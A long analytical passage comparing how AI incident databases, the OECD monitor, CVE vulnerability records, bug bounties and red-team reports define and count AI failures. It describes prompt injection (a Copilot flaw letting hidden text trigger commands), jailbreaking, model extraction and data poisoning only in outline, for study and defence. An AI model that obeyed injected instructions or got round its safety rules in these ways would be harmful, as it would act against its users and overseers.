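Agarwal and Nene looked at six AIAAIC entries from 2024 with a worldwide scope. Two were about AI training, for which Adobe had used competitors' images and OpenAI had used material from YouTube. In the others, scientific journals published papers with AI-generated introductions, ChatGPT gave gibberish answers, an image generator produced pornographic pictures of celebrities, and Microsoft's Copilot generated fake comments by Vladimir Putin on the death of Alexei Navalny. Agarwal and Nene judged that the journals' case did not meet an OECD definition of an AI incident, and that the two training cases might count, depending on the definition. The OECD's current wording covers breaches of intellectual property law, so whether the training cases count would now depend on whether the copying was illegal, while AIAAIC could record them as soon as people objected.

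AIAAIC also covers "hype", so a company that oversells its product can be listed even if the product has injured nobody. Job losses and environmental damage have their own categories too. Both are hard to record in collections that require a distinct event, because they usually build up through many ordinary decisions. Lawful redundancies break no labour right, so they would meet the OECD's definition only if they counted as harm to a community.

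### Sixty-nine harms

AIAAIC's current harm taxonomy came from a working group it opened to volunteers in June 2023. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) complain that existing schemes mostly cater to practitioners and governments and neglect the wider public. They wanted categories that campaigners, journalists and citizens could use to report what had happened to them. They classified harms and left causes for later, since a person can describe a lost job or a false arrest without knowing how the software works.

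More than 25 people took part, meeting at least every two weeks. The group took no money from companies or governments, although its members included a researcher at Volkswagen and an official in India's telecommunications department, both acting in a personal capacity. It surveyed about 50 people on what they needed from the repository, compared earlier taxonomies, drew on human rights charters and asked outside experts for comments. Members then labelled real entries independently and discussed their disagreements. In nine rounds between February and April 2024, they made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents.

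Abercrombie and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as the kappa that MIT used. They adjusted the definitions each week to raise the score. A higher score could mean that the definitions had become clearer, or only that a small group had learned to think alike. They acknowledge that nobody outside the group had yet tested the scheme, which matters a good deal because the taxonomy is meant for the public.

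The result has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms.

| Type of harm | Specific harms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | Impersonation, loss of copyright |
| Physical | 4 | Bodily injury, loss of life |
| Psychological | 11 | Addiction, radicalisation |
| Reputational | 2 | Defamation, loss of trust |
| Financial and business | 7 | Loss of livelihood, monopolisation |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 11 | Discrimination, loss of privacy |
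| Societal and cultural | 15 | Job losses, stereotyping |
| Political and economic | 7 | Electoral interference, concentration of power |
| Environmental | 8 | Excessive water use, electronic waste |

Annotators may attach as many harms to an entry as they find. They mark each harm "actual" if the sources explicitly state that it occurred, and "potential" if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely.

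Entry AIAAIC1439, "OpenAI scrapes YouTube to train GPT-4", shows how this works. Its basic fields are simple: the year is 2024, the country is "Global", the developer is OpenAI and the system is GPT-4. AIAAIC opens its own harm data only to registered members, but applying the published definitions to the headline gives something like this:

| Type | Specific harm | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
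| Autonomy | IP/copyright loss | Actual, if the reports state that OpenAI misused protected work | People lost control of their videos |
| Societal and cultural | Cheating/plagiarism | Actual | OpenAI used other people's words without consent |
| Societal and cultural | Breach of ethics/values/norms | Actual | A "perceived" breach is enough |
| Financial and business | Livelihood loss | Potential | The model may compete with the people who made the videos |
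| Financial and business | Increased competition | Potential | OpenAI may gain market share by unethical means |

A single act of copying receives three labels for actual harm, while a crash that killed a pedestrian might receive only one, "loss of life". Adding up the labels across the repository would therefore give more weight to disputes that touch many categories than to deaths. The third label is also a problem because, if a perceived breach of norms counts as an actual harm, almost every controversy involves at least one harm by definition.

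A strict annotator might reject the whole entry, because Abercrombie and colleagues define harm as damage that results from the use of a system, and OpenAI was still building this one. But their list also includes the exploitation of workers who help develop AI, so they can't have meant to exclude development altogether.

### Incidents and hazards for governments

The OECD began by defining its terms. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) offers definitions that governments can share while each decides which events it wants to deal with. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

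- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm.

In the case of the pharmacy assistant, the child's night in hospital would be an incident. If the parent had checked the label in time, the wrong answer would be a hazard, and so would the faulty dosage information before anybody asked about it. The AI Incident Database would instead count the near miss as an incident and the faulty information as an "issue". Incident counts from the two collections would therefore measure different things, even if both had collected the same stories.

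The OECD requires an incident to involve actual harm, but its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that the organisation does not independently verify the news stories it uses. The monitor therefore also contains allegations, but without the "reportedly" that the AI Incident Database's editors add to their titles.

### How one event becomes several records

The monitor has no editor like Atherton choosing what to read. A commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into clusters. It passes on the clusters that mention AI, about 1,000 a day. Since November 2024 the OECD has used language models for most of the remaining work, in four steps:

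1. A small model discards clusters that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
2. The models classify each article separately, and the most common answer decides the label for the cluster. If two of three articles describe a hazard, an "incident" becomes a hazard.
3. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in the other fields. It uses three articles from different outlets, which the OECD selects by the outlets' rank in their own countries.
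4. Software finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new cluster belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new record.

The OECD says in one place that its monitor records around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it records an average of 30. Even at the lower rate, the monitor would add more records in a year than AIAAIC has collected since 2019.

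The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days. The OECD chose this period to catch the peak of the coverage, and it acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. Suppose newspapers report the child's illness on 1 March, a regulator opens an inquiry on 20 March, the parents sue in June and the chain settles in October. The monitor could record four events for one illness. The comparison of summaries in the last step should prevent some of this duplication, but a story about a settlement may not look much like a story about a sick child. In the AI Incident Database, the later stories would normally join the first as extra reports on one incident.

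This double counting affects some harms more than others. If the chain quietly pays the parents, the case will probably remain a single record. But when a failure leads to lawsuits, inquiries and new laws, the monitor counts it again at each stage, so its totals partly measure how long people fought over a failure.

Speed can also leave records out of date, because the model writes the summary and fills in the fields when the record first appears. If a victim dies two weeks after a crash, the original record may still list an injury, and the death may appear as a new event.

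The OECD monitor's purpose clearly shapes its numbers. The OECD wants to inform governments in real time and can't wait months to see how a story develops, so it stops after four days, which a historian using the same newspapers would have no reason to do.

The monitor also lets the OECD check whether its definitions work on real cases. *AI Incidents*, the OECD's overview of the project, calls this a "reality check". It says the available data show an exponential increase in incidents, but also that media reports probably cover only a small subset of them. As with any collection, growth in the total need not mean more harm, and in this one repeated coverage of old cases could add to the total.

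### Twenty-nine questions

The monitor's fields include the type and severity of harm, the people affected, the industry, the country and the "AI principle" most closely related to the event. The principles come from a 2019 OECD recommendation that AI be, among other things, fair, transparent, secure and accountable. The OECD's mandate includes helping governments put the recommendation into practice. An official can use the principle field to look up which principle comes up most often in a country or an industry.

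The OECD's principles fit poorly when somebody uses AI to commit a crime. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who gave 830,000 euros to fraudsters who used fake videos and images to pose as Brad Pitt. A model asked for the closest principle could choose safety, digital security or accountability with about equal reason. AIAAIC's taxonomy has a category for impersonation, and it would also let annotators record that Pitt lost control of his likeness.

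In 2025 the OECD published a standard set of questions for reporting incidents, which it hopes national authorities will adopt. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible criteria from four existing frameworks: the AI Incident Database and the OECD's own incident monitor, product recall portal and AI classification system. They kept 29, ten because they appeared in at least three of the four frameworks and 19 because they added something essential. A criterion could therefore qualify as recurrent without appearing in the AI Incident Database, the only source from outside the OECD. The classification system, which the OECD designed to connect technical features with its principles, also supplied five of the new framework's eight headings.

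Perset and colleagues kept a smaller share of the technical criteria than of any other kind. They kept four of the 25 candidate criteria about data and models, and one of those four concerns usage rights. They kept nine of the 14 about basic details such as the title and date. They note that particular authorities may want to ask for more information about causes, especially from organisations with privileged access.

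Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory. AIAAIC's form makes different questions compulsory:

| Question | AIAAIC's form | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which organisation developed or deployed the system? | Required | Optional |
| What is the system's name? | Optional | Optional, along with its version |
| When and where did it happen? | Required, including where the controversy spread | Optional |
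| What was the harm? | Required, as a description of actual or potential effects | Required, as a choice of types |
| How severe was it? | No separate question | Required |
| How was the AI system related to the incident? | No separate question | Required |

A campaigner can do little with an incident record that doesn't name an organisation, but an official counting the serious incidents that affected hospitals doesn't need the name. Neither form requires the software version, which an engineer would want. The forms show their makers' priorities more clearly than the collected records do, because journalists influenced the records but not the forms.

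The framework's list of links between a system and an incident also suits some readers better than others. It has six categories: direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance and intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. The fourth covers both a doctor who accepts a diagnostic tool's wrong suggestion and someone who uses facial recognition to spy on people. A prosecutor would want to separate these. An engineer would probably call the doctor's case a malfunction, since the tool gave the wrong answer. The case of the parent who trusted the pharmacy assistant could fall under "direct cause" or "overreliance". Submitters may tick both, but whether they do will affect how often the technology seems to be at fault.

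The framework has had little chance to bring in new sources so far because the OECD is still developing the public submission form that would use it. The OECD also plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. If it adds many of these, the monitor's contents could change greatly even though its purpose stays the same.

### What the founders said

In June and July 2021, Rodrigues and colleagues interviewed people behind four early databases: McGregor, Pownall, and the makers of two smaller collections that have since gone offline or stopped growing. *Where in the World Is AI* recorded helpful uses of AI as well as harmful ones. The *AI Incident Tracker*, unrelated to MIT's project of the same name, was Patrick Hall's list of links to news articles.

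Rodrigues and colleagues concluded that all four collections had much the same aim, to raise awareness of harm so that people could prevent it in future, and the same main audience, the developers and managers of AI systems. This makes it harder to argue that purposes explain taxonomies, because the collections still differed. One collected successes, Hall's list had no categories, and AIAAIC paid special attention to secrecy.

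Perhaps the stated aim was too general to distinguish the databases, since almost anyone who keeps a list of failures would say they want to prevent more. Founders may also describe their aims differently to different people. AIAAIC's representative told the researchers that it offered impartial data and took no view on what users did with it. Within a few weeks, the project was using a public relations magazine to argue for transparency. The two positions are compatible, but someone who had only the interview would not know that the project also campaigned. A database's required questions and counting rules are better evidence of its purpose than a founder's summary.

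The interviews also raised a concern that framing incidents as human rights violations might put off the intended audience. Rodrigues and colleagues disagreed, arguing that the framing would help the human rights community act on the records. AIAAIC already used human and civil rights as one of its risk labels. By 2024, when its working group was writing for citizens and campaigners, human and civil rights had become one of the nine main types of harm, with 11 subdivisions. The sources had changed little, so the new audience is the more likely reason for the change.

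Purpose has had much less effect on where the stories come from. The working group wanted a taxonomy that would suit different countries and cultures, but Agarwal and Nene found that 46.9% of AIAAIC's incidents in May 2024 concerned the United States alone, followed by the United Kingdom with 6.5%. The companies most often listed as deployers in the AI Incident Database were also American, led by Tesla, Facebook and Google. The OECD ranks outlets within each country, which may spread its coverage more evenly, but its monitor still can't include incidents that no news outlet reported.

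### Trouble and attention

If incidents reach these collections through public controversy, the controversies deserve study too. In *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*, Shaffer Shane (2023) argues that people create incidents as much as they find them. His example is a test from September 2020, in which a Twitter user posted two very tall images, each with Barack Obama's face at one end and Republican senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. Twitter's software cropped the images for the preview and showed McConnell both times.

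The post spread around the world, and other users repeated the test with different faces, including characters from *The Simpsons*. Twitter later abandoned the cropping algorithm and said it should not have used any algorithm for the task.

Shaffer Shane explains this success with ideas from the feminist theorist Sara Ahmed, who describes how people deliberately make trouble to expose harmful arrangements. They point out something others have overlooked, draw everyone's attention to it, and present it as a harm that needs a remedy. He suggests that on social media this depends on a format strangers can copy and evidence that still makes sense when a newspaper reprints it, and the tall images had both. He wants researchers to study past incidents this way to learn how the public comes to influence AI design.

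His account also helps explain why controversy is a poor measure of harm. A welfare algorithm that wrongly cuts people's payments may do far more damage than a badly cropped photograph, but each victim sees only a letter about their own case, with no picture to share and no test that strangers can repeat at home. The two images of Obama and McConnell were not enough to establish how often the cropping software favoured white faces, but they started an argument that led to a change in the product.

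This objection matters little to someone studying accountability. Public attention is part of what they want to understand, and a record of which failures forced a company to respond is useful even if worse failures went unnoticed. But the objection is much more serious for managing risk, which Abercrombie and colleagues also recommend their taxonomy for and describe as a matter of both likelihood and expected harm. A risk manager can use the taxonomy to check for harms they would otherwise have forgotten, but they can't tell from the number of controversies in each category how likely any of those harms are.

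## Vulnerability databases and bug bounties, which record what can be fixed

Security engineers want to know which product has a flaw, how urgent it is and who can repair it. They can record a flaw before it harms anyone. Their main list is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which McGregor used as a model for the AI Incident Database. Each flaw gets a number so that makers, users and researchers can be sure they are discussing the same one. Reports come from product makers, independent researchers and national response teams, so newspapers have little influence on the list's contents.

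### A number, a type and a score

Black Kite's *The AI Factor* lists a flaw in GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, as CVE-2025-53773. The flaw allowed prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the assistant will read. The attacker could then run commands on the programmer's computer. To record a flaw like this, somebody has to give it a number, a type and a severity score.

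The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the first chance to number a flaw to the authorised organisation with the most suitable remit, often the product's maker. If the flaw is already public and the maker declines or does not reply within 72 hours, the programme's coordinators judge whether the flaw is real and, if it is, tell another organisation to number it. Other organisations should agree when a maker accepts that a flaw exists, but they are not expected to agree when a maker denies one.

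The record must also identify the type of flaw, preferably with a label from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of the kinds of mistake that make products insecure. Whoever writes the record could classify the Copilot flaw by its cause (the assistant treated a stranger's text as instructions), its result (commands ran without permission), or both.

The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3, a score from 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and anything above that is "critical". An analyst answers fixed questions about how difficult the attack is and what it could damage, and each answer has a weight. If the damage stays within the part of the system that has the flaw, version 3.1 uses these formulas:

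**impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]**

**exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U**

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (somebody alters data) and availability (the system stops working). V depends on how close the attacker must get, K on how complex the attack is, P on what access the attacker needs beforehand, and U on whether a victim must do something. The score is the sum of impact and exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

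Black Kite gives the Copilot flaw a score of 7.8. The formulas produce that score for an attack that takes effect on the programmer's own machine (0.55), is simple (0.77), needs no prior access (0.85), depends on some action by the programmer (0.62) and could destroy confidentiality, integrity and availability (0.56 each). These values give 5.873 for impact and 1.835 for exploitability, which add up to 7.708, rounded up to 7.8. The same attack carried out directly over a network would score 8.8. Neither formula includes the number of people who use the product or have been harmed.

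The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copies every CVE record into its National Vulnerability Database. NIST staff used to add their own severity score and a list of affected products, but they fell behind as submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would add details only to priority cases, which include flaws on a government list of those already exploited by attackers (The Hacker News, 2026). NIST also stopped routinely adding a second score where the submitter had supplied one. A maker can therefore confirm that its product has a flaw, choose the flaw's type and set the flaw's only score, unless a user asks NIST for another.

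### One fix, one record

The CVE rules call for separate numbers when flaws are "independently fixable", and every record must name at least one product that is or may be affected. The Copilot flaw would be one record whether attackers had used it against 5,000 programmers or never used it at all. Two mistakes that cause trouble only in combination count as one flaw. If three assistants contain the same faulty code, the flaw gets one number, but if three companies each make the same mistake in their own code, the flaws get three.

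This way of counting suits people who manage repairs, because each record corresponds roughly to one job. It is harder to apply to language models. Many applications are open to prompt injection because they rely on a model that cannot reliably tell its instructions from the other text it reads. Under the rules, when applications become vulnerable by using another product, each gets its own number if it failed to use that product in an available secure way, but one number covers them all if no secure way exists. It is not clear whether a language model can ever read untrusted text safely, so the same weakness could appear as one record or as hundreds. An organisation that is unsure should assign separate numbers, which raises the total.

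### Failures that do not fit

CVE defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that allow a breach of security policy. The pharmacy assistant's wrong dose fits neither part of the definition, because nobody attacked anything. If an outsider could break in and replace the children's dose with the adult one, the assistant would have a vulnerability, even though the harm to the child would be the same.

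Some failures cannot be fixed by replacing a single part. A chatbot's tendency to flatter its users may come from its training as a whole, and its developer can retrain it and hope the flattery becomes rarer. A CVE record should state which versions of a product contain the fix, but it is hard to name a fixed version when training has reduced a behaviour without removing it.

Bias has the same problem, and it usually involves no attacker. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) reproduces a report about a model that rates text as positive or negative. The model's rating of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" depended on which country was named. Nobody stole or altered anything, and the fault appears only when someone compares the ratings for many countries.

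The format also excludes products that work as designed. The rules exclude general-purpose software that somebody deliberately made malicious, since the harm it does is not a mistake. By the same reasoning, an app for making fake nude images has no flaw, because it does what its maker and user want.

The rules forbid organisations from deciding whether to assign a number solely on the basis that a product uses AI, but specialists disagree about which AI failures qualify. The CVE Program (2025) recorded that a survey of its AI working group had produced "surprisingly mixed results". The group later drafted guidance, and the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* report its view that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (2026), Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues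 still called for clear standards for classifying weaknesses specific to AI.

Without such standards, totals vary widely. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) counted four AI-related CVE records in 2024, all of them prompt injections, because it excluded secondary tools such as website plugins with AI features. TrendAI's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counted more than 6,000 AI-related vulnerabilities since 2018, including flaws in infrastructure and supply chains. The difference in periods is far too small to explain the gap. Both companies sell security products, and neither count is much use without knowing which vulnerabilities it includes.

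### What companies will pay for

Many companies publish a disclosure policy that tells outsiders how to report flaws, and some run a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies with substantial AI products, drawn from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They found no channel for reporting flaws at 96 of the companies, while about 40% of the 264 ran a bounty. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of AI flaw.

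| Type of failure | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

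Companies readily accept AI flaws that resemble ordinary security breaches. They also accept model extraction, probably because it threatens their own intellectual property, as Piao and colleagues suggest. Only one policy accepted hallucinations, which mostly hurt the user. The parent who received the wrong dose could have reported the error, but would have had no prospect of a reward from most of these companies.

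Companies most often excluded failures because they had no demonstrable effect on security (eight companies) or were expected behaviour (seven). Five companies excluded failures that nobody could reproduce consistently. Google notes in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be infeasible. OpenAI argues that model safety problems are not separate flaws it can fix directly. It is one of eight companies that send such reports to another channel, which pays nothing.

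A policy that doesn't mention AI flaws doesn't necessarily exclude them. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, has such a policy but has fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code. Thirteen bounty programs had separate price ranges for AI flaws, and nine of them paid more for these than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity.

To compare the policies with recorded harm, Piao and colleagues linked 320 incidents in the AI Incident Database to 47 of the companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of all the companies accepted reports about such content. OpenAI was the company most often involved in the misinformation cases, and its policy put such problems "strictly out of scope". Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave considerable attention to model theft and to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead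 a model, but those two subjects accounted for less than 10% of the incidents.

Academic research looked more like the bounties. More than half the AI papers at four security conferences were about adversarial examples, model extraction or the poisoning of training data. Piao and colleagues concede that the similarity is partly a result of the sample, since researchers who study discrimination tend to publish elsewhere. The incident database is also skewed because it relies on the press, so it will miss flaws that companies quietly repair and over-represent embarrassing chatbot answers. But the companies state the bounties' exclusions themselves, and a different sample of incidents would not remove them.

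Policies also tended to follow research and public incidents. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the sample explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection, which the software company Asana mentioned in its policy as early as 2020.

The purpose of a bug bounty programme helps determine which reports it receives. A company offers money for reports of the flaws it wants to fix, and researchers who hope to be paid will presumably look for those flaws first.

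### Wider lists for AI

Several groups have tried to record more kinds of failure while keeping the discipline of vulnerability records. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposed a parallel system with its own "AI-CVE" numbers and "AI-CWE" types. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a non-profit project, already had a taxonomy that covered security, ethics and performance, so it could include biased models as well as stolen ones. Auditors could sort the records by effect, and developers could sort them by the stage of work at which a problem arose.

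AVID remained small for years. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports on its website. Its 2026 relaunch added 277 reports and narrowed the scope to general-purpose AI, such as chatbots, agents and the tools for building them. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that every new entry will for now be a "report", which documents one occurrence of a failure. AVID reserves "vulnerability" for a failure that recurs, and has stopped adding vulnerabilities until the field agrees on what an AI vulnerability is.

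Majumdar also made AVID's own taxonomy one of several that users can apply to the same records. He argues that security teams think in severity scores, policy teams in regulatory categories and engineers in stages of development. His new design lets readers use categories that suit their purpose, but it doesn't change which records are available. In AVID's *Database*, the first 58 reports of 2026 all concern flaws that already had CVE numbers. Dozens of jailbreaks follow, and then more than 50 consecutive reports from an automated scan of a single Chinese model. The scan produced one report for each test, so the number of records depends on how many tests the scanner runs. AVID's taxonomy covers ethics, but most of the collection now comes from security lists and automated tools, which are the easiest sources to import.

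MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that also acts as the CVE programme's secretariat, records attack techniques in its ATLAS knowledge base. Each entry describes a technique that attackers could use against many AI systems, such as poisoning a model's training data. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques, 46 narrower variants and 33 case studies that September. A later count by EC-Council, a training company, gives 170 techniques, probably including variants, and 57 case studies. ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, with "feasible" meaning that the technique has worked in research.

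A technique stays in ATLAS after one product is repaired, because other products may still be vulnerable to it. Keeping it listed helps defenders who want to rehearse an attack before anyone tries it. MITRE (2026) describes software that lets them simulate prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. But ATLAS organises everything around an adversary, so, like CVE, it would not include the pharmacy's neglected dosage file.

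The broadest proposal is in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which McGregor co-wrote. It builds on work from 2025 and defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition requires neither an attacker nor a victim. A biased hiring tool would qualify if its developer had promised fairness, and perhaps even if the promise was only implicit.

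Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that a researcher whose discovery affected several companies would have to fill in a different form for each one. OpenAI's bounty form had seven fields and the ATLAS form had 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously. Developers said they needed to know the exact model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, but most forms had no field for any of these details except the model's name.

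Their own form begins by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. It asks the last question because possessing the evidence may itself be a crime, and it directs those reports elsewhere. For other flaws, the answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and a reporter can send the finished report to several companies and databases at once. The categories of harm come largely from AIAAIC, whose working group wrote them for the public.

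Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built a working demonstration. Several organisations have agreed to receive its reports, but the team has not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. A common form should make it easier to report bias or a harmful answer, but each company still decides what to do about the report.

### What happens when someone corrects the records

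Vulnerability records should be easier to analyse than news stories, because specialists write them and they have numbered entries and standard fields. In *Cleaning the NVD*, Anwar, Abusnaina and colleagues (2020) tested this by looking for inconsistent entries in about 107,000 records that the National Vulnerability Database held in May 2018, correcting what they could and repeating some common analyses.

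The dates changed the most. The date in each original record is the day the flaw entered the database, which can be weeks after it became public. By those dates, four of the ten busiest days for new flaws were New Year's Eves, which an analyst could have misread as companies releasing bad news while journalists were on holiday. Anwar and colleagues followed the links in the records to find earlier announcements, and New Year's Eve dropped out of the top ten. The count for 31 December 2004 fell from 1,098 flaws to 175. By the corrected dates, most disclosures came early in the week.

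Severity ratings also changed. About two-thirds of the records had scores only from version 2 of CVSS, so Anwar and colleagues trained a model to predict their version 3 ratings. Under version 2, 37% of all flaws were "high", the top rating. With the predicted ratings, 60% were "high" or "critical". Among records with official version 3 scores, the most common type of critical flaw was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Across the whole database, it was SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. This difference could affect which defences a company decides to buy. However, the model predicted the right severity level only 86% of the time, and much of the change came from applying a newer scale to old flaws, not from correcting errors.

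Correcting company names did not change which ten companies had the most flaws, or their order, although Oracle gained more than 100. But nearly 1,000 of the records with a wrong company name were critical under the predicted scores, and someone who searched for flaws in their own software by its maker's name could have missed them. The problem persists. *VulCPE* (2025) combined the company names from two vulnerability data sources and found that standardising the spelling reduced the number of distinct names by 48%.

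These audits show that standard fields do not guarantee comparable entries. Trends that run past early 2024 need extra caution, because that is when NIST began accumulating a large backlog of records it had not analyzed itself.

The totals are also harder to interpret because AI tools now find many of the flaws. The National Vulnerability Database added 45,207 flaws between January and 27 July 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). That was already close to the 48,171 reported for the whole of 2025 in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Attackers had used only 1.3% of the flaws that AI discovered, the same rate as for other flaws. In terms of the identity at the start, the probability of being recorded has risen, while software has probably not become much more dangerous in a year.

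### Why security engineers keep the unit narrow

The main argument for the CVE format is that makers can repair only the flaws they know about, so a rising total of recorded flaws can be good news. Each record names a product, which usually has an owner who can change it. The record should also identify the affected and repaired versions, so customers can check whether they are still at risk. By contrast, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found no field for the software version in either the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC.

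The CVE Program has applied the same priorities to the large number of flaws discovered by AI. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find in other people's software. The companies could not number flaws that have no meaningful relevance to security in practice. They would also have to propose a fix where feasible, which a collection meant for counting failures would have no reason to require.

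Piao and colleagues cite earlier research in which bounties brought in more reports, often at a lower cost than internal security work. Most of that research concerns ordinary software, so it is weaker evidence about AI models. In defence of narrow policies, they also compare chatbots to spell-checkers. Nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in an abusive letter, and a company could argue that misuse of its chatbot isn't a flaw either.

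The comparison works better for deliberate misuse than for the pharmacy assistant, whose user wanted a correct answer. It also makes it easy for a company to define its most common failures as someone else's responsibility. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track harmful content through separate reporting channels and share the data with outside researchers, though they do not ask companies to pay bounties for it. The pharmacy chain would need both kinds of record. Repairing the dosage file would protect the next child, but the repair ticket would not show how many families had already followed the wrong advice.

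## Red-team reports, and a registry that pools them with accidents

The pharmacy chain could have hired a team to try to make the assistant fail before launch. Testers asked to behave like worried parents might have found the wrong dose within an hour, but testers asked whether a stranger could get at customers' records would have spent their time on data theft and might never have mentioned fever medicine. A red-team report contains only failures that somebody went looking for, so its contents depend heavily on the client's brief.

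Clients want different things. A company about to release a product wants to know what to repair first. A developer or a government may want to know whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a predefined level of skill that triggers extra precautions. A researcher may want to demonstrate that a kind of failure is possible, which takes only one success. None of them necessarily needs to know how often the failure would happen to ordinary users.

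In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed industry cases and the research literature and found it unclear what exactly red-teaming means or what part it could play in regulation. They thought red-teaming might be useful as a broad label for work on reducing harm, but that treating it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". Readers of a red-team report therefore have to check what was tested, whether the safeguards were on, what counted as a failure, and the denominator of any success rate.

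### Testing products before release

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. Some of the products were standalone models, and others were complete applications, such as assistants that read a user's email. The team only looks for problems, and the product groups have to fix them.

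The testers describe each finding in a fixed form that covers the system, the person they were imitating, the tactics and techniques they used, the weakness and the impact. They plan an operation by choosing a harmful impact and working back to the ways it could come about. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that this produces findings closer to real risks than starting from a clever attack would. It also means somebody has usually named the harm before the first test. For security, many of the names come from two MITRE catalogues, ATLAS and an older one for ordinary computer attacks. For safety, the team and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI agree on categories such as hate speech and self-harm, in line with company policy.

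This way of planning saves effort. For example, testers may not need to check whether a small model with only a rudimentary knowledge of weapons could help someone build one. But a reader who finds no weapons failures in the files can't tell whether the model passed or wasn't tested.

Testers don't always imitate a hostile user. Two of the five published case studies involve ordinary users, one talking to a chatbot in distress after losing a relative, the other asking an image generator for pictures of bosses and secretaries. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone has worked to extract it, and they complain that most safety research assumes an attacker. Even their own form reflects this assumption, since the entry for the distressed user lists "Defense Evasion" as a tactic, although that user isn't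 trying to evade anything.

Bullwinkel and colleagues give no overall failure rate. Such a rate would be hard to interpret, because each operation had its own target and the testers could change their approach until something worked. They did send each prompt to the image generator 50 times and label the results by hand, which gives a rate for those prompts but not for the ones users will type. They say that after a single harmful answer, testers may not know how likely it is to recur, why the model gave it, or whether everyone would agree that it was harmful. A benchmark is better for comparing models because it gives every model the same tests, but it can measure only the harms its designers had in mind, and Microsoft's testers also try to find new ones.

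The same team has published a failure taxonomy for AI agents. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team based the first edition on its own tests, comments from other parts of the company and interviews with outside practitioners. The taxonomy separates security failures, in which a system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures unique to agents from older ones, such as bias, that matter more once a system can act. If an agent gave some users worse service than others, that would be a safety failure, even though no attacker was involved.

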